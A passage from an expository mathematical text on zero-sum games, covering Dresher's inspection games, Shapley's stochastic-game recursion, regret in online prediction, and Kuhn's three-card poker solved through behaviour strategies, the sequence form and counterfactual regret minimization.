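| Violate | −1 | 1 |
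| Wait | 1 | 0 |

The first row contains payoffs the players receive on day one, and the second row contains the values of the game that remains on day two. If the violator acts on day one with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 − 2p against an inspection and p against no inspection. These are equal at p = 1/3, which guarantees the violator an expected payoff of 1/3. The matrix is symmetric, so the inspector can limit the violator to 1/3 by inspecting on day one with probability 1/3.

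This calculation replaced a whole day of play with a number. We can check it against the table of complete plans:

| Violator's plan | Inspect on day 1 | Inspect on day 2 | Never inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate on day 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then violate if the inspection is gone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then violate in any case | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wait, then violate if the inspection is left | 0 | −1 | 1 |
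| Never violate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The violator earns an expected payoff of exactly 1/3 in every column by following the first plan with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. If the inspector chooses day 1 with probability 1/3 and day 2 with probability 2/3, the violator's expected payoffs in the rows are 1/3, 1/3, −1/3, −2/3 and 0. So the value over mixtures of complete plans is also 1/3. The violator can follow the second plan only because the public record shows whether the inspection has been used.

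### Dresher's inspection games

The two-day game is the smallest case of a model that Dresher developed at the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). The inspector in this model may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as items from an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

Let v(n, m) be the violator's value with n days and m inspections left. It is 1 if there are no inspections left and at least one day, and 0 if the inspector can inspect every day. In all other cases, v(n, m) is the value of this matrix:

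| Violator \ Inspector | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | v(n − 1, m − 1) | v(n − 1, m) |

Dresher found an explicit solution. Writing C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i days out of n,

v(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

With one inspection, the violator's value is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two days, 1/2 for three and 3/5 for four. The inspector inspects on the first day with probability 1/(n + 1). With ten days and five inspections, the value is 126/638, or about 0.2.

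The recursion for ten days and five inspections needs fewer than 50 two-by-two matrices, whereas the inspector can choose the five days in 252 ways, each a different course of play. Von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the number of matrices grows only polynomially with the days and inspections, while the game tree grows exponentially. The recursion is smaller because it only has to track how many inspections are left, not when the inspector used the others.

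Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe a variant in which never violating is as bad for the violator as getting caught, so the violator has to violate on some day. Both players can ignore what they see along the way. The inspector picks m days at random in advance, the violator picks one day at random, and the inspector catches the violation with probability m/n.

### The general recursion

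Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced a much wider class of games with the same structure. It was the first general dynamic model of a game, according to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015).

A stochastic game has finitely many states, and each player has finitely many actions. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) presents a version in which both players know the current state k and simultaneously choose actions i and j. Player 1 receives g(k, i, j) from player 2, and both players see both actions. Chance then selects the next state k′ with probability q(k′ | k, i, j), and both players see that state too. In the inspection game, the state consists of the number of inspections left and whether the violation is still to come.

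Let V_n(k) be the number that the following recursion assigns to state k with n rounds left, where V_0(k) = 0:

V_n(k) = val [ g(k, i, j) + Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) · V_{n−1}(k′) ].

The sum runs over all next states k′, and val is the value of the matrix with rows i and columns j. Each entry is the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the rounds that follow. The 1928 theorem ensures that each matrix has a value.

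One of Renault's examples shows how the solution changes with the time left. Player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R. The pair (T, L) pays 0 and the players choose again in the next round. The pairs (T, R) and (B, L) pay 1 in this round and in every remaining round, and (B, R) pays 0 from then on. With n rounds left, the matrix is

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | V_{n−1} | n |
| B | n | 0 |

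and its value is n²/(2n − V_{n−1}). This gives V_1 = 1/2, V_2 = 8/7 and V_3 = 63/34. Player 1's optimal probability of T is 1/2 in the last round, 4/7 with two rounds left and 21/34 with three. A player who used the same probabilities in every round would therefore do worse, even though the state stays the same.

Shapley's games have no fixed number of rounds. After each round, play stops with probability at least s > 0, whatever the players do. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows that cutting such a game off after t rounds changes its value by at most (1 − s)^t · M/s, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. If s is 1/10 and M is 1, cutting the game off after 100 rounds changes its value by less than 0.0003.

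### Proof by backward induction

The recursion defines V_n(k) one matrix at a time. It remains to show that V_n(k) is the value of the whole game when both players may use strategies that respond in any way to all past states and actions. Since both players remember everything, it doesn't matter whether they randomize over complete plans in advance or separately in each round.

We claim that, from state k with n rounds left, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least V_n(k), and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most V_n(k). The claim is trivial when no rounds are left. We assume it holds for n − 1 rounds.

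Player 1 draws the first action from an optimal mixed strategy x for the matrix in the recursion. After seeing the new state k′, player 1 switches to a strategy that guarantees V_{n−1}(k′) in the remaining rounds. Player 2 may use any strategy at all. It assigns some probabilities y to the first action, and it leads to some expected payoff c(i, j, k′) from the later rounds, which may depend on everything that happened in the first. The total expected payoff is

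Σ x_i y_j [ g(k, i, j) + Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) · c(i, j, k′) ].

By assumption, c(i, j, k′) is at least V_{n−1}(k′), whatever player 2 does later. Replacing it with V_{n−1}(k′) cannot raise the total and gives the expected payoff of x against y in the matrix game. Since x is optimal in that game, this payoff is at least V_n(k). Exchanging the players' roles and reversing the inequalities gives the claim for player 2.

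The maxmin value of the whole game is thus at least V_n(k), and the minmax value is at most V_n(k). The maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value, so both equal V_n(k).

The strategies in this proof are Markov strategies, meaning that they depend only on the current state and the number of rounds left. Each of them meets its guarantee even if the opponent uses the full history. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, therefore states Shapley's theorem with the same value whether the minimum and maximum range over all strategies or only over Markov strategies.

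### Where the proof needs the public history

Player 1 picks a separate continuation strategy for each new state k′, so player 1 must know which state has occurred. The other half of the proof requires the same of player 2. A player who could not tell two states apart would have to use the same continuation strategy in both. In the inspection game, for example, the violator needs the public record to choose the best plan for day two.

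Because the history is public, the matrix entries are also fixed numbers. Once both players know k′, the value of the remaining game does not depend on the probabilities of their earlier actions. If player 2 knew only that the state was either k′ or k″, the best continuation would depend on how likely each state was, and therefore on player 1's earlier probabilities. The entry for a pair of actions would then change with player 1's mixed strategy, and the game would no longer reduce to a fixed matrix.

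The players need not see every action if they know everything that matters for the rest of the game. In Dresher's game, an inspector who stays away never learns whether a violation occurred that day. Von Stengel explains that this is harmless because nothing the inspector does after an undetected violation makes a difference. The inspector can therefore always act as if the violation were still to come.

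The inspector's ignorance could matter if the violator may act more than once, but it makes no difference in the following example. Suppose there are three days, one inspection and up to two violations, each worth 1 if uncaught, and that the game ends with a payment of 1 to the inspector when a violation is caught. The game is worth 3/4 to the violator, compared with 1/2 if only one violation is allowed. The inspector's optimal probability of inspecting on day one is 1/4 in both games. If the inspector stays away that day, the optimal probability on day two is 1/3, whether one or two violations are still possible.

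Von Stengel proves that the inspector's probabilities do not depend on the number of violations left exactly when the penalty for a caught violation is a fixed multiple of the reward for a successful one. With other penalties, an inspector who knows this number would adjust the probabilities to it, and an inspector who does not know it could not follow that strategy.

### Perfect information and Zermelo's theorem

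In a game such as chess, only one player has a choice at each position. The matrix in the recursion then has a single row or column, so its value is its smallest or largest entry. The player to move picks the action that leads to this entry and does not need to randomize. Repeating this step from the last move back to the first gives both players optimal pure strategies, which guarantee the value even against an opponent who randomizes.

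For chess with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the argument shows that White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Game theorists trace this theorem to a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The argument also allows chance moves, so it covers backgammon with a limit on the number of moves.

*Perfect information* can also mean that, in each round, one player sees the other's action before replying, as in *Ergodicity conditions for zero-sum games* (2014), where the minimizing player moves first. The same recursion then gives the value over any finite number of rounds, and both players have optimal strategies that choose a single action in each situation.

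The value of the inspection game depends on the order of moves within a day. If the inspector has to announce each day whether there will be an inspection, the violator acts on the day without one and gets 1. If the inspector sees what the violator is doing before deciding, the inspector saves the inspection until the violator acts, and the violator can get no more than 0. When both move simultaneously, the value is 1/3.

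### Optimal regret in online prediction

The previous section used two learners with small regret to prove the minimax theorem. Conversely, exchanging minimum and maximum in each round gives the smallest regret that any learner can achieve.

A forecaster predicts a sequence of T outcomes, each 0 or 1. In each round the forecaster announces a number p between 0 and 1, and then the environment chooses the outcome y. The forecaster loses |p − y|. An adversary may choose the sequence, as in the online learning problems that Orabona studies. The regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the loss of the better of two constant forecasts, always 0 and always 1. The environment is player 1 and tries to make the regret large, and the forecaster is player 2.

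Both sides know all past outcomes, so we can solve the game backward from the last round. Take T = 2 and suppose that the first outcome was 1. If the second is also 1, the forecaster loses 1 − p and the better constant forecast loses nothing in total. If the second is 0, the forecaster loses p and the better constant forecast loses 1 in total. The second round therefore adds 1 − p or p − 1 to the regret. The best forecast is p = 1, which makes both 0. By symmetry, the second round also adds 0 if the first outcome was 0. In the first round, the forecaster loses 1 − p or p, so the best forecast is 1/2 and the optimal regret is 1/2.

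In every round, the forecaster minimizes first and the environment then maximizes. Letting the environment randomize changes nothing, because it sees the forecast before it moves. But the expected loss is linear in p and in the environment's probability r of choosing 1, so the two can trade places. Now the environment announces r first and the forecaster responds with the best p for that r. After this exchange in every round, from the last to the first, the environment has specified the probability of each outcome given all earlier ones. These probabilities together form a probability distribution over whole sequences. The optimal regret is therefore the largest value, over all such distributions, of

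(expected loss of a forecaster who knows the distribution) − (expected loss of the better constant forecast in hindsight).

The worst distribution for the forecaster is a fair coin in every round. The forecaster then loses 1/2 per round on average, whatever the forecast, and the better constant forecast loses the smaller of the number of zeros and the number of ones. For T = 2, that number is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, so the expected losses are 1 and 1/2, and the regret is 1/2, as before. The regret is about 4 for 100 rounds and about 0.4 times the square root of T for large T.

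A fair coin is optimal because changing one outcome changes the smaller count by at most 1. In each round, the forecaster can therefore choose p so that both outcomes lead to the same regret, and the value of the round is 1/2 plus the average of the two values that can follow. Averaging over all rounds gives the fair-coin formula. The choice of p also gives a forecast for every situation, although the argument began with an environment that announces its probabilities first.

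### A gambler against the world

Frongillo (2025) applies the exchange to probability theory in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*. One of his examples is how to divide the prize when a contest ends early, a problem that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed in 1654. Alexa and Calen play best of three for $100, and Alexa has lost the first match, so she must win both remaining matches to get the prize.

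Frongillo describes a game between two outsiders, World and Gambler. World chooses a probability distribution over the results of the remaining matches. Gambler bets on each match at even odds, knowing the results so far, and may bet any amount on either side. World's payoff is the expected value of Alexa's prize minus Gambler's expected winnings, so World is player 1 and Gambler is player 2.

Pascal reasoned backwards. If Alexa wins the next match, Gambler bets $50 on her in the last one, so World's payoff from that point is $50 whether she wins (100 − 50) or loses (0 + 50). If she loses the next match, her claim is worth nothing and Gambler stops betting. The claim will therefore be worth $50 or $0 after the next match, and a $25 bet on Alexa in that match makes World's payoff $25 in both cases.

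Fermat counted outcomes instead, which corresponds to World moving first. If World gave either player a better than even chance in some match, Gambler could make World's payoff arbitrarily low by betting enough on that player. World therefore makes every match even. Each of the four possible sequences has probability 1/4, only one of them earns Alexa the prize, and World's payoff is again $25.

Gambler's bets have no upper limit, but World's probabilities form a closed and bounded set. By Sion's theorem, limiting one player this way is enough for the minimax equality to hold in a single round. In a paper he labels as work in progress, Frongillo proves a minimax theorem for any finite number of rounds under more general conditions. He extends the equality from one round to many using the tower property, by which the price of a gamble over several rounds equals today's price of its price tomorrow.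 Shapley's recursion uses the same step, with values instead of prices.

Such a theorem can turn a statement about a family of probability distributions into a betting strategy that works against all of them. Frongillo requires for this that World can switch from one distribution in the family to another after any sequence of outcomes. The family of all sequences of fair bets meets this condition, but the family of coins with a fixed, unknown bias does not, because World cannot change the bias partway through. The proof for stochastic games relies on the same freedom, since each player can choose a new continuation strategy after every public history.

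## Three-card poker and strategies for a whole game

After every round of Shapley's stochastic games, both players know everything that matters for the rest of play, so the remaining game has a fixed value. In poker, each player holds cards the opponent cannot see, so the value of a position mid-hand depends on how both players would have played other cards. Von Neumann's theorem still applies to poker if each player chooses a strategy for the whole hand. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn completely solved a small version that still involves bluffing.

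### Rules and plans

The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player antes one chip and draws a card, and nobody sees the third card. Player 1 then either passes or bets one more chip, and play continues in one of five ways.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | | 1 with the higher card, −1 with the lower |
| Pass | Bet | Fold | −1 |
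| Pass | Bet | Call | 2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |
| Bet | Fold | | 1 |
| Bet | Call | | 2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |

There are six possible deals, so a hand can go in 30 ways.

Player 1 has three plans for each card: bet, pass and fold to a bet, or pass and call a bet. There are only three because a plan to bet does not need to cover what happens after a pass. This gives 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 pure strategies. For each card, player 2 needs a reply to a pass and a reply to a bet. That makes four plans per card and 4 · 4 · 4 = 64 pure strategies. The payoff matrix therefore has 27 · 64 = 1,728 entries.

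Kuhn made the game much smaller by discarding plans that never do better than some other plan. Calling with the Jack always loses and folding the King always gives up a win, so neither player should do either. Player 2 also gains nothing by passing with the King. If player 1 bets first with the Queen, player 2 folds a Jack and calls with a King. Player 1 does at least as well by passing and then calling, which loses the same two chips to a King and may win more from a Jack if player 2 bluffs. Similarly, player 2 should not bet the Queen after a pass, because player 1 would call only with a King.

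Five decisions are left, and we can describe each by a probability:

- α: player 1 bets first with the Jack, which is a bluff.
- β: player 1 calls a bet with the Queen after passing.
- γ: player 1 bets first with the King.
- ξ: player 2 bets with the Jack after a pass, which is also a bluff.
- η: player 2 calls a bet with the Queen.

### The optimal strategies

Adding up player 1's expected payoffs over the six deals, each of which has probability 1/6, gives

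6u = (α − β) + ξ(3β − γ − 1) + η(γ − 3α).

Player 1 can make both brackets after ξ and η equal to zero by choosing α = γ/3 and β = (1 + γ)/3. Then 6u = −1/3, and the payoff is −1/18 whatever player 2 does with the Jack and the Queen. Sorting the same formula by player 1's probabilities gives

6u = −ξ + α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) + γ(η − ξ).

With ξ = η = 1/3, all three brackets are zero and the payoff is again −1/18. Each player can therefore guarantee this payoff, so −1/18 is the value of the game.

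Player 2 has only this one optimal way to play, while Player 1 has one for each value of γ from 0 to 1.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bluffs with the Jack | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Player 1 calls with the Queen | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Player 1 bets first with the King | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Player 2 bluffs with the Jack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 2 calls with the Queen | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

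Player 1 bluffs one third as often as they bet with the King. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker programs to take advantage of weak opponents, uses the strategy with γ = 1 as a reference opponent.

The game has no value in pure strategies. Setting each of the five probabilities in the formula to 0 or 1 shows that player 1 can guarantee a payoff of only −1/6, while player 2 can limit player 1 to no less than 1/6. This duality gap of 1/3 disappears when the players can randomize.

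Kuhn attributes the first player's disadvantage to having to take the initiative. On average it costs one chip in 18 hands.

### Checking deviations

The formula leaves out the plans that Kuhn removed, so we must still check that they do not help. Against player 2's optimal strategy, each of player 1's plans for a card contributes a fixed amount to the expected payoff. The table gives these amounts in eighteenths of a chip.

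| Card | Pass, then fold | Pass, then call | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −6 | −9 | −6 |
| Queen | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| King | 4 | 7 | 7 |

For example, suppose player 1 bets first with the Queen. If player 2 has the Jack, player 2 folds and player 1 wins 1. If player 2 has the King, player 2 calls and player 1 loses 2. Each deal has probability 1/6, so betting contributes −1/6, or −3/18, to player 1's expected payoff. Passing contributes −2/18.

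The payoff of each of the 27 pure strategies is the sum of one entry from each row. The best sum is −6 − 2 + 7 = −1, so no plan earns more than −1/18. The plans Kuhn removed for player 1 (calling with the Jack, betting with the Queen and folding the King) all do strictly worse, so they do not appear in any optimal strategy.

Player 1 can lose by bluffing at the wrong rate. Suppose player 1 always bets with the King and calls with the Queen two thirds of the time, as in the optimal strategy with γ = 1, but bluffs at a different rate. Player 2's best response depends on how often a bet comes from the Jack.

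| Player 1 bluffs with probability | Player 2 folds the Queen | Player 2 calls with the Queen | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/9 | 1/18 | −1/9 |
| 1/3 | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| 1 | 1/18 | −5/18 | −5/18 |

If player 1 never bluffs, a bet always means that player 1 holds a King. Player 2 can then fold every Queen, and player 1 loses twice as much as necessary. If player 1 always bluffs, player 2 can call with every Queen, and player 1 loses five times as much as necessary.

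The optimal amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for other bets. With an ante of one chip and a bet of b chips, the value is −b²/(6(2 + b)) for b up to 1, −b(2 − b)/(6(2 + b)) for b between 1 and 2, and 0 for b of 2 or more.

| Bet | Value for player 1 | Player 1's first move | Player 2's bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −1/60 | always bets the King, bluffs with probability 1/5 | 1/5 |
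| 1 | −1/18 | any γ, bluffs with probability γ/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/2 | −1/28 | always passes | 3/7 |
| 2 or more | 0 | always passes | none needed |

Player 1's disadvantage is largest when the bet equals the ante. When the bet is large, player 1 never bets first, even with the King, and waits for player 2 to bet. Kuhn calls passing with the King "underbidding". In the original game, player 1 underbids with probability 1 − γ, so strategies with 0 < γ < 1 involve both bluffing and underbidding.

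### Why the last decision has no value of its own

Backward induction would begin with the last decision of a hand, for example when player 1 has passed with the Queen and player 2 has bet. Folding gives −1. The payoff from calling depends on whether player 2 has the Jack or the King. Player 2 always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack with probability ξ, so a bet comes from the Jack with probability ξ/(1 + ξ). The expected payoff from calling is

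2 · ξ/(1 + ξ) − 2 · 1/(1 + ξ) = −2(1 − ξ)/(1 + ξ).

This is −2 if player 2 never bluffs and 0 if player 2 always bluffs. It equals −1 only at ξ = 1/3, where player 1 is indifferent between folding and calling.

We therefore cannot replace the last decision with a number and work backwards from there. The number depends on what player 2 would do with a Jack, even in hands where player 2 holds the King. Programs that solve only part of a poker game during play have to track this dependence.

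The exchange of minimum and maximum avoids the problem if x and y stand for strategies for the whole hand. For the table with 27 rows and 64 columns, the 1928 theorem gives

max over mixed x of min over mixed y of u(x, y) = min over mixed y of max over mixed x of u(x, y) = −1/18.

### Products of probabilities

Poker players look at their card and decide, perhaps at random, what to do now. A behaviour strategy describes this more naturally than a mixed strategy, in which a player draws one of 27 complete plans before the hand. Player 1's behaviour strategy also needs only six probabilities, while a mixed strategy needs 27. Each of the six covers one of the decisions that *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) lists for the first player: a first move with each card, and a reply to a bet with each card.

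Von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly to behaviour strategies, because the expected payoff can be nonlinear in a player's probabilities, whereas with mixed strategies it is linear. The probability of reaching the end of a hand is the product of the probabilities along the path. If player 1 passes with probability p and then calls with probability c, the payoff from calling is multiplied by p · c. Von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, identifies this nonlinearity as the obstacle to using behaviour strategies as they stand.

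In three-card poker, this can even violate von Neumann's property (K), which requires that if two strategies each have a payoff of at least r, so does every strategy between them. Suppose player 2 always bets after a pass and calls a bet, whatever the card. Player 1 has the Queen, so player 2 has the Jack or the King with probability 1/2 each. Player 1's expected payoff is 0 from betting first or from passing and then calling, and −1 from passing and then folding.

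Now compare these two behaviour strategies for the Queen:

- Bet with probability 1. If this player ever passed, he or she would fold to a bet.
- Pass with probability 1 and call with probability 1.

Both strategies earn 0. In the strategy halfway between them, player 1 bets with probability 1/2 and, after passing, calls with probability 1/2. So player 1 passes and then folds with probability 1/4, which makes the expected payoff −1/4, less than either original strategy earns.

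A mixed strategy that picks each of these two plans with probability 1/2 still earns 0, because it never combines passing with folding. The payoff formula with α, β and γ had no such products because, after Kuhn's simplifications, player 1 makes only one random decision with any given card.

### Kuhn's theorem

We can avoid this obstacle when players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have known and done. Kuhn's theorem, published in 1953, states that for every mixed strategy of such a player, there is a behaviour strategy that reaches every position with the same probability, whatever the other players do. The two strategies therefore always give the same expected payoff.

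We can see how this works by mixing three plans for the Queen:

| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bet | 1/2 |
| Pass, then call | 1/3 |
| Pass, then fold | 1/6 |

The equivalent behaviour strategy passes with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Player 1 faces a bet only after passing, which rules out the first plan. Of the remaining plans, the one that calls has probability 1/3, so the behaviour strategy calls with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

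The general proof uses the same step at every information set I. Let S(I) be the total probability of the plans that include all the player's own actions on the way to I, and let S(I, a) be the total probability of those that also choose action a there. The behaviour strategy chooses a with probability

b(a | I) = S(I, a) / S(I).

If S(I) is zero, the player never reaches I and can choose anything there.

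Now follow a path through the game tree on which the player acts at I1, I2, …, Ik and chooses a1, a2, …, ak. The plans that lead to I2 are exactly those that choose a1 at I1, so S(I2) = S(I1, a1), and so on down the path. Each numerator in the product

S(I1, a1)/S(I1) · S(I2, a2)/S(I2) · … · S(Ik, ak)/S(Ik)

cancels the next denominator. Since S(I1) = 1, only S(Ik, ak) is left, and this is the probability that the mixed strategy chooses all of these actions. The moves of chance and the opponent contribute the same factors in both cases, so every path has the same probability.

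Perfect recall makes S(I) well defined. If the player's own earlier actions differed between positions in I, S(I) could also differ between them, and a single probability b(a | I) could not fit them all.

Conversely, a player can turn a behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy by drawing an action for every information set in advance. This requires only that no play passes through the same information set twice. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits this direction to Norman Dalkey and proves that Kuhn's condition is also necessary. If a player may forget, some mixed strategy has no equivalent behaviour strategy, and exchanging max and min over behaviour strategies can change the value. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) extend Kuhn's theorem to games with a continuum of actions, which they describe without a tree.

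Many mixed strategies can correspond to the same behaviour strategy. Kuhn found 12 basic optimal mixed strategies for player 1 in three-card poker, from which all others result by averaging, and they reduce to seven points on the line given by γ. Player 2 has two basic optimal mixed strategies:

- Bluff with the Jack but fold the Queen, call with the Queen but never bluff, or do neither, each with probability 1/3.
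- Both bluff with the Jack and call with the Queen with probability 1/3, and otherwise do neither.

The first mixed strategy never combines bluffing with calling, and the second always does. Both are equivalent to the behaviour strategy ξ = η = 1/3, because player 2 holds only one card in any hand and so never faces both decisions.

### Interchange over behaviour strategies

Kuhn's theorem lets us transfer the minimax equality to behaviour strategies. Every mixed strategy of player 1 has a behaviour strategy with the same expected payoff against every strategy of player 2, and vice versa. The security levels that player 1 can reach are therefore the same with either kind of strategy, and so is the highest of them. The same holds for player 2. Moreover, player 2's best response to a fixed strategy is always available as a pure plan, which is both a mixed and a behaviour strategy. It follows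 that

max over behaviour x of min over behaviour y of u = min over behaviour y of max over behaviour x of u,

and both sides equal the value over mixed strategies. This holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game in which both players have perfect recall.

The equality holds even though the payoff lacks property (K). The 1928 theorem gives sufficient conditions for interchanging max and min, and a change of variables can show that a game meets them even when it does not seem to.

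### The sequence form

The sequence form represents strategies compactly and keeps the payoff linear, whereas mixed strategies involve too many plans and behaviour strategies make the payoff nonlinear. It assigns each sequence of a player's own actions a realization weight, which is the product of the player's probabilities of choosing those actions. The probabilities of chance events and the opponent's actions are left out.

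In three-card poker, player 1 has four sequences for each card: bet, pass, pass and call, and pass and fold. Together with the empty sequence, which stands for not having acted yet, this makes 3 · 4 + 1 = 13. Player 2 also has 13 sequences, because there are two replies to a pass and two replies to a bet for each card. For the optimal strategy with γ = 1/2, player 1's weights are:

| Card | Bet | Pass | Pass, call | Pass, fold |
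|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Queen | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| King | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The empty sequence has weight 1. A list of nonnegative weights x describes a strategy if and only if the weights satisfy these equations:

- x(empty) = 1.
- For each card, x(bet) + x(pass) = x(empty).
- For each card, x(pass, call) + x(pass, fold) = x(pass).

Player 1 thus has seven linear equations. Player 2 also has seven, one for the empty sequence and one for each of six information sets. A player finds the probability of an action by dividing the weight of the sequence ending in that action by the weight of the sequence before it. With the King, for example, player 1 calls with probability (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. This also requires perfect recall, because each information set must have a single preceding sequence whose weight is the divisor.

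The expected payoff is now a sum over the 30 possible hands. Each term is the probability of the deal, the payoff, player 1's weight and player 2's weight multiplied together. If player 1 has the King, player 2 has the Queen, and player 2 calls a bet, the term is

1/6 · 2 · x(King: bet) · y(Queen: call a bet).

Each term of the payoff contains one weight of player 1 and one of player 2, however many actions the sequences have, so the payoff is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. The sequence-form payoff matrix has 13 · 13 = 169 entries, of which 30 can be nonzero.

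The difference between the number of pure strategies and the number of sequences grows quickly with the number of cards. With ten different cards and the same betting rules, player 1 would have 3^10 = 59,049 pure strategies and player 2 would have 4^10, more than a million, but each player would have only 41 sequences.

Realization weights also resolve the example with the Queen. Averaging the weights for "bet" and "pass, call" gives 1/2 for betting, 1/2 for passing, 1/2 for passing and calling, and 0 for passing and folding. The player therefore always calls after passing and still earns 0. Averaging these weights has the same effect as mixing plans, unlike averaging behaviour probabilities.

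Each player's set of weights is closed, bounded and convex, and the payoff is linear in each player's weights. The minimax theorem for matrix games therefore applies, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped without building a table of plans.

### A linear program as large as the tree

We can find the optimal weights with a linear program. Write A for the payoff matrix of the sequence form, Ex = e for player 1's equations and Fy = f for player 2's. Suppose that player 2's weights y are fixed. Player 1's best response solves the linear program

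maximize x · (Ay), subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

By the duality theorem, its optimal value equals that of the dual program

minimize e · u, subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay.

Player 2 wants to choose y to make this number as small as possible. Both steps are now minimizations, so we can combine them into one program by treating y as unknown too:

minimize e · u, subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

For three-card poker, this program has 20 unknowns: the 13 weights in y and one number in u for each of player 1's seven equations. For each information set of player 1, the corresponding number in u bounds how much player 1 can contribute to the expected payoff from there on.

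For the Queen, let s be the bound at the second decision, after a pass and a bet, and let t be the bound at the first decision. Let bJ and bK be player 2's probabilities of betting with the Jack and with the King after a pass. The two inequalities at the second decision are

s ≥ −(bJ + bK)/6 for folding and s ≥ 2(bJ − bK)/6 for calling.

At the first decision, passing leads either to a showdown or to the second decision, so

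t ≥ s + [(1 − bJ) − (1 − bK)]/6.

Another inequality requires t to be at least the payoff from betting. With player 2's optimal strategy, bJ = 1/3 and bK = 1. Both inequalities for s then give s ≥ −2/9, the inequality for passing gives t ≥ −1/9, and the one for betting gives t ≥ −1/6. The smallest t is therefore −1/9, or −2 eighteenths, which is the best entry in the Queen's row of the table of deviations. The bounds for the Jack and the King are −6 and 7 eighteenths, and the objective is the sum of all three bounds, −1/18.

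These inequalities follow the tree from the last decision back to the first, as in backward induction. But player 2's probabilities remain unknowns in the program, so the solver finds player 2's strategy and the value of every position at the same time.

Player 1 has a similar program that maximizes a lower bound on the payoff. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value, which gives another proof of the minimax equality for games with perfect recall. A player never has more sequences than the tree has positions, so the size of the program grows in proportion to the tree.

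The Russian mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published this method in the early 1960s, but researchers writing in English overlooked it for decades. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo independently described one player's strategies by sequences and gave an algorithm that solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Their program still used pure strategies for the other player, so it could have exponentially many inequalities, which the algorithm generated as needed. Von Stengel used sequences for both players in a 1996 paper.

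### Counterfactual regret minimization

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has nearly 10^18 positions, too many for the linear program. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a learning method that needs much less memory and also gives another proof of the minimax equality.

Two learners with low regret make the duality gap small, as in Orabona's proof for matrices. In principle, each learner could treat every complete plan as a row or column, but there are far too many plans. Counterfactual regret minimization instead runs a small learner at each information set, which chooses only among the actions available there.

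The learners need a suitable payoff. The counterfactual value of an action a at information set I is

the sum over the positions in I of (probability that chance and the opponent lead there) × (expected payoff after a).

The formula leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I, as if the player had done everything possible to get there. The counterfactual regret for a is the value of a minus the value of the player's current behaviour at I, summed over all iterations so far. Under a rule called regret matching, the player chooses each action in the next iteration with probability proportional to its regret if that is positive, and with probability 0 otherwise. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

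Suppose both players begin by choosing every action with probability 1/2. Consider player 1's Queen after a pass and a bet. Player 2 has the Jack or the King, and in each case the deal and player 2's bet have a combined probability of 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12. Calling has a counterfactual value of (2 − 2)/12 = 0, and folding has −2/12 = −1/6. The current strategy chooses each half the time, so its value is −1/12, and the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. In the second iteration, player 1 therefore always calls with the Queen.

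The same calculation for player 2's Jack after a pass gives −1/12 for bluffing and −1/6 for passing, so player 2 always bluffs in the second iteration. Neither player should always bluff with the Jack. As the opponent's behaviour changes, the regrets change too, and the average strategies approach an optimal pair.

### The regret bound

The proof has two parts. The first shows that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets.

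At a player's last decision, the regret from that point on is the regret at that information set. At an earlier information set I, the best alternative in hindsight chooses some action a at I and then plays as well as possible afterwards. Its advantage over the actual behaviour is the gain from choosing a at I, with later behaviour unchanged, plus the gain from better behaviour later. The first gain is at most the regret at I, and the second is at most the sum of the regrets from the next information sets on. Working back to the start of the game, we find that the player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at all of that player's information sets.

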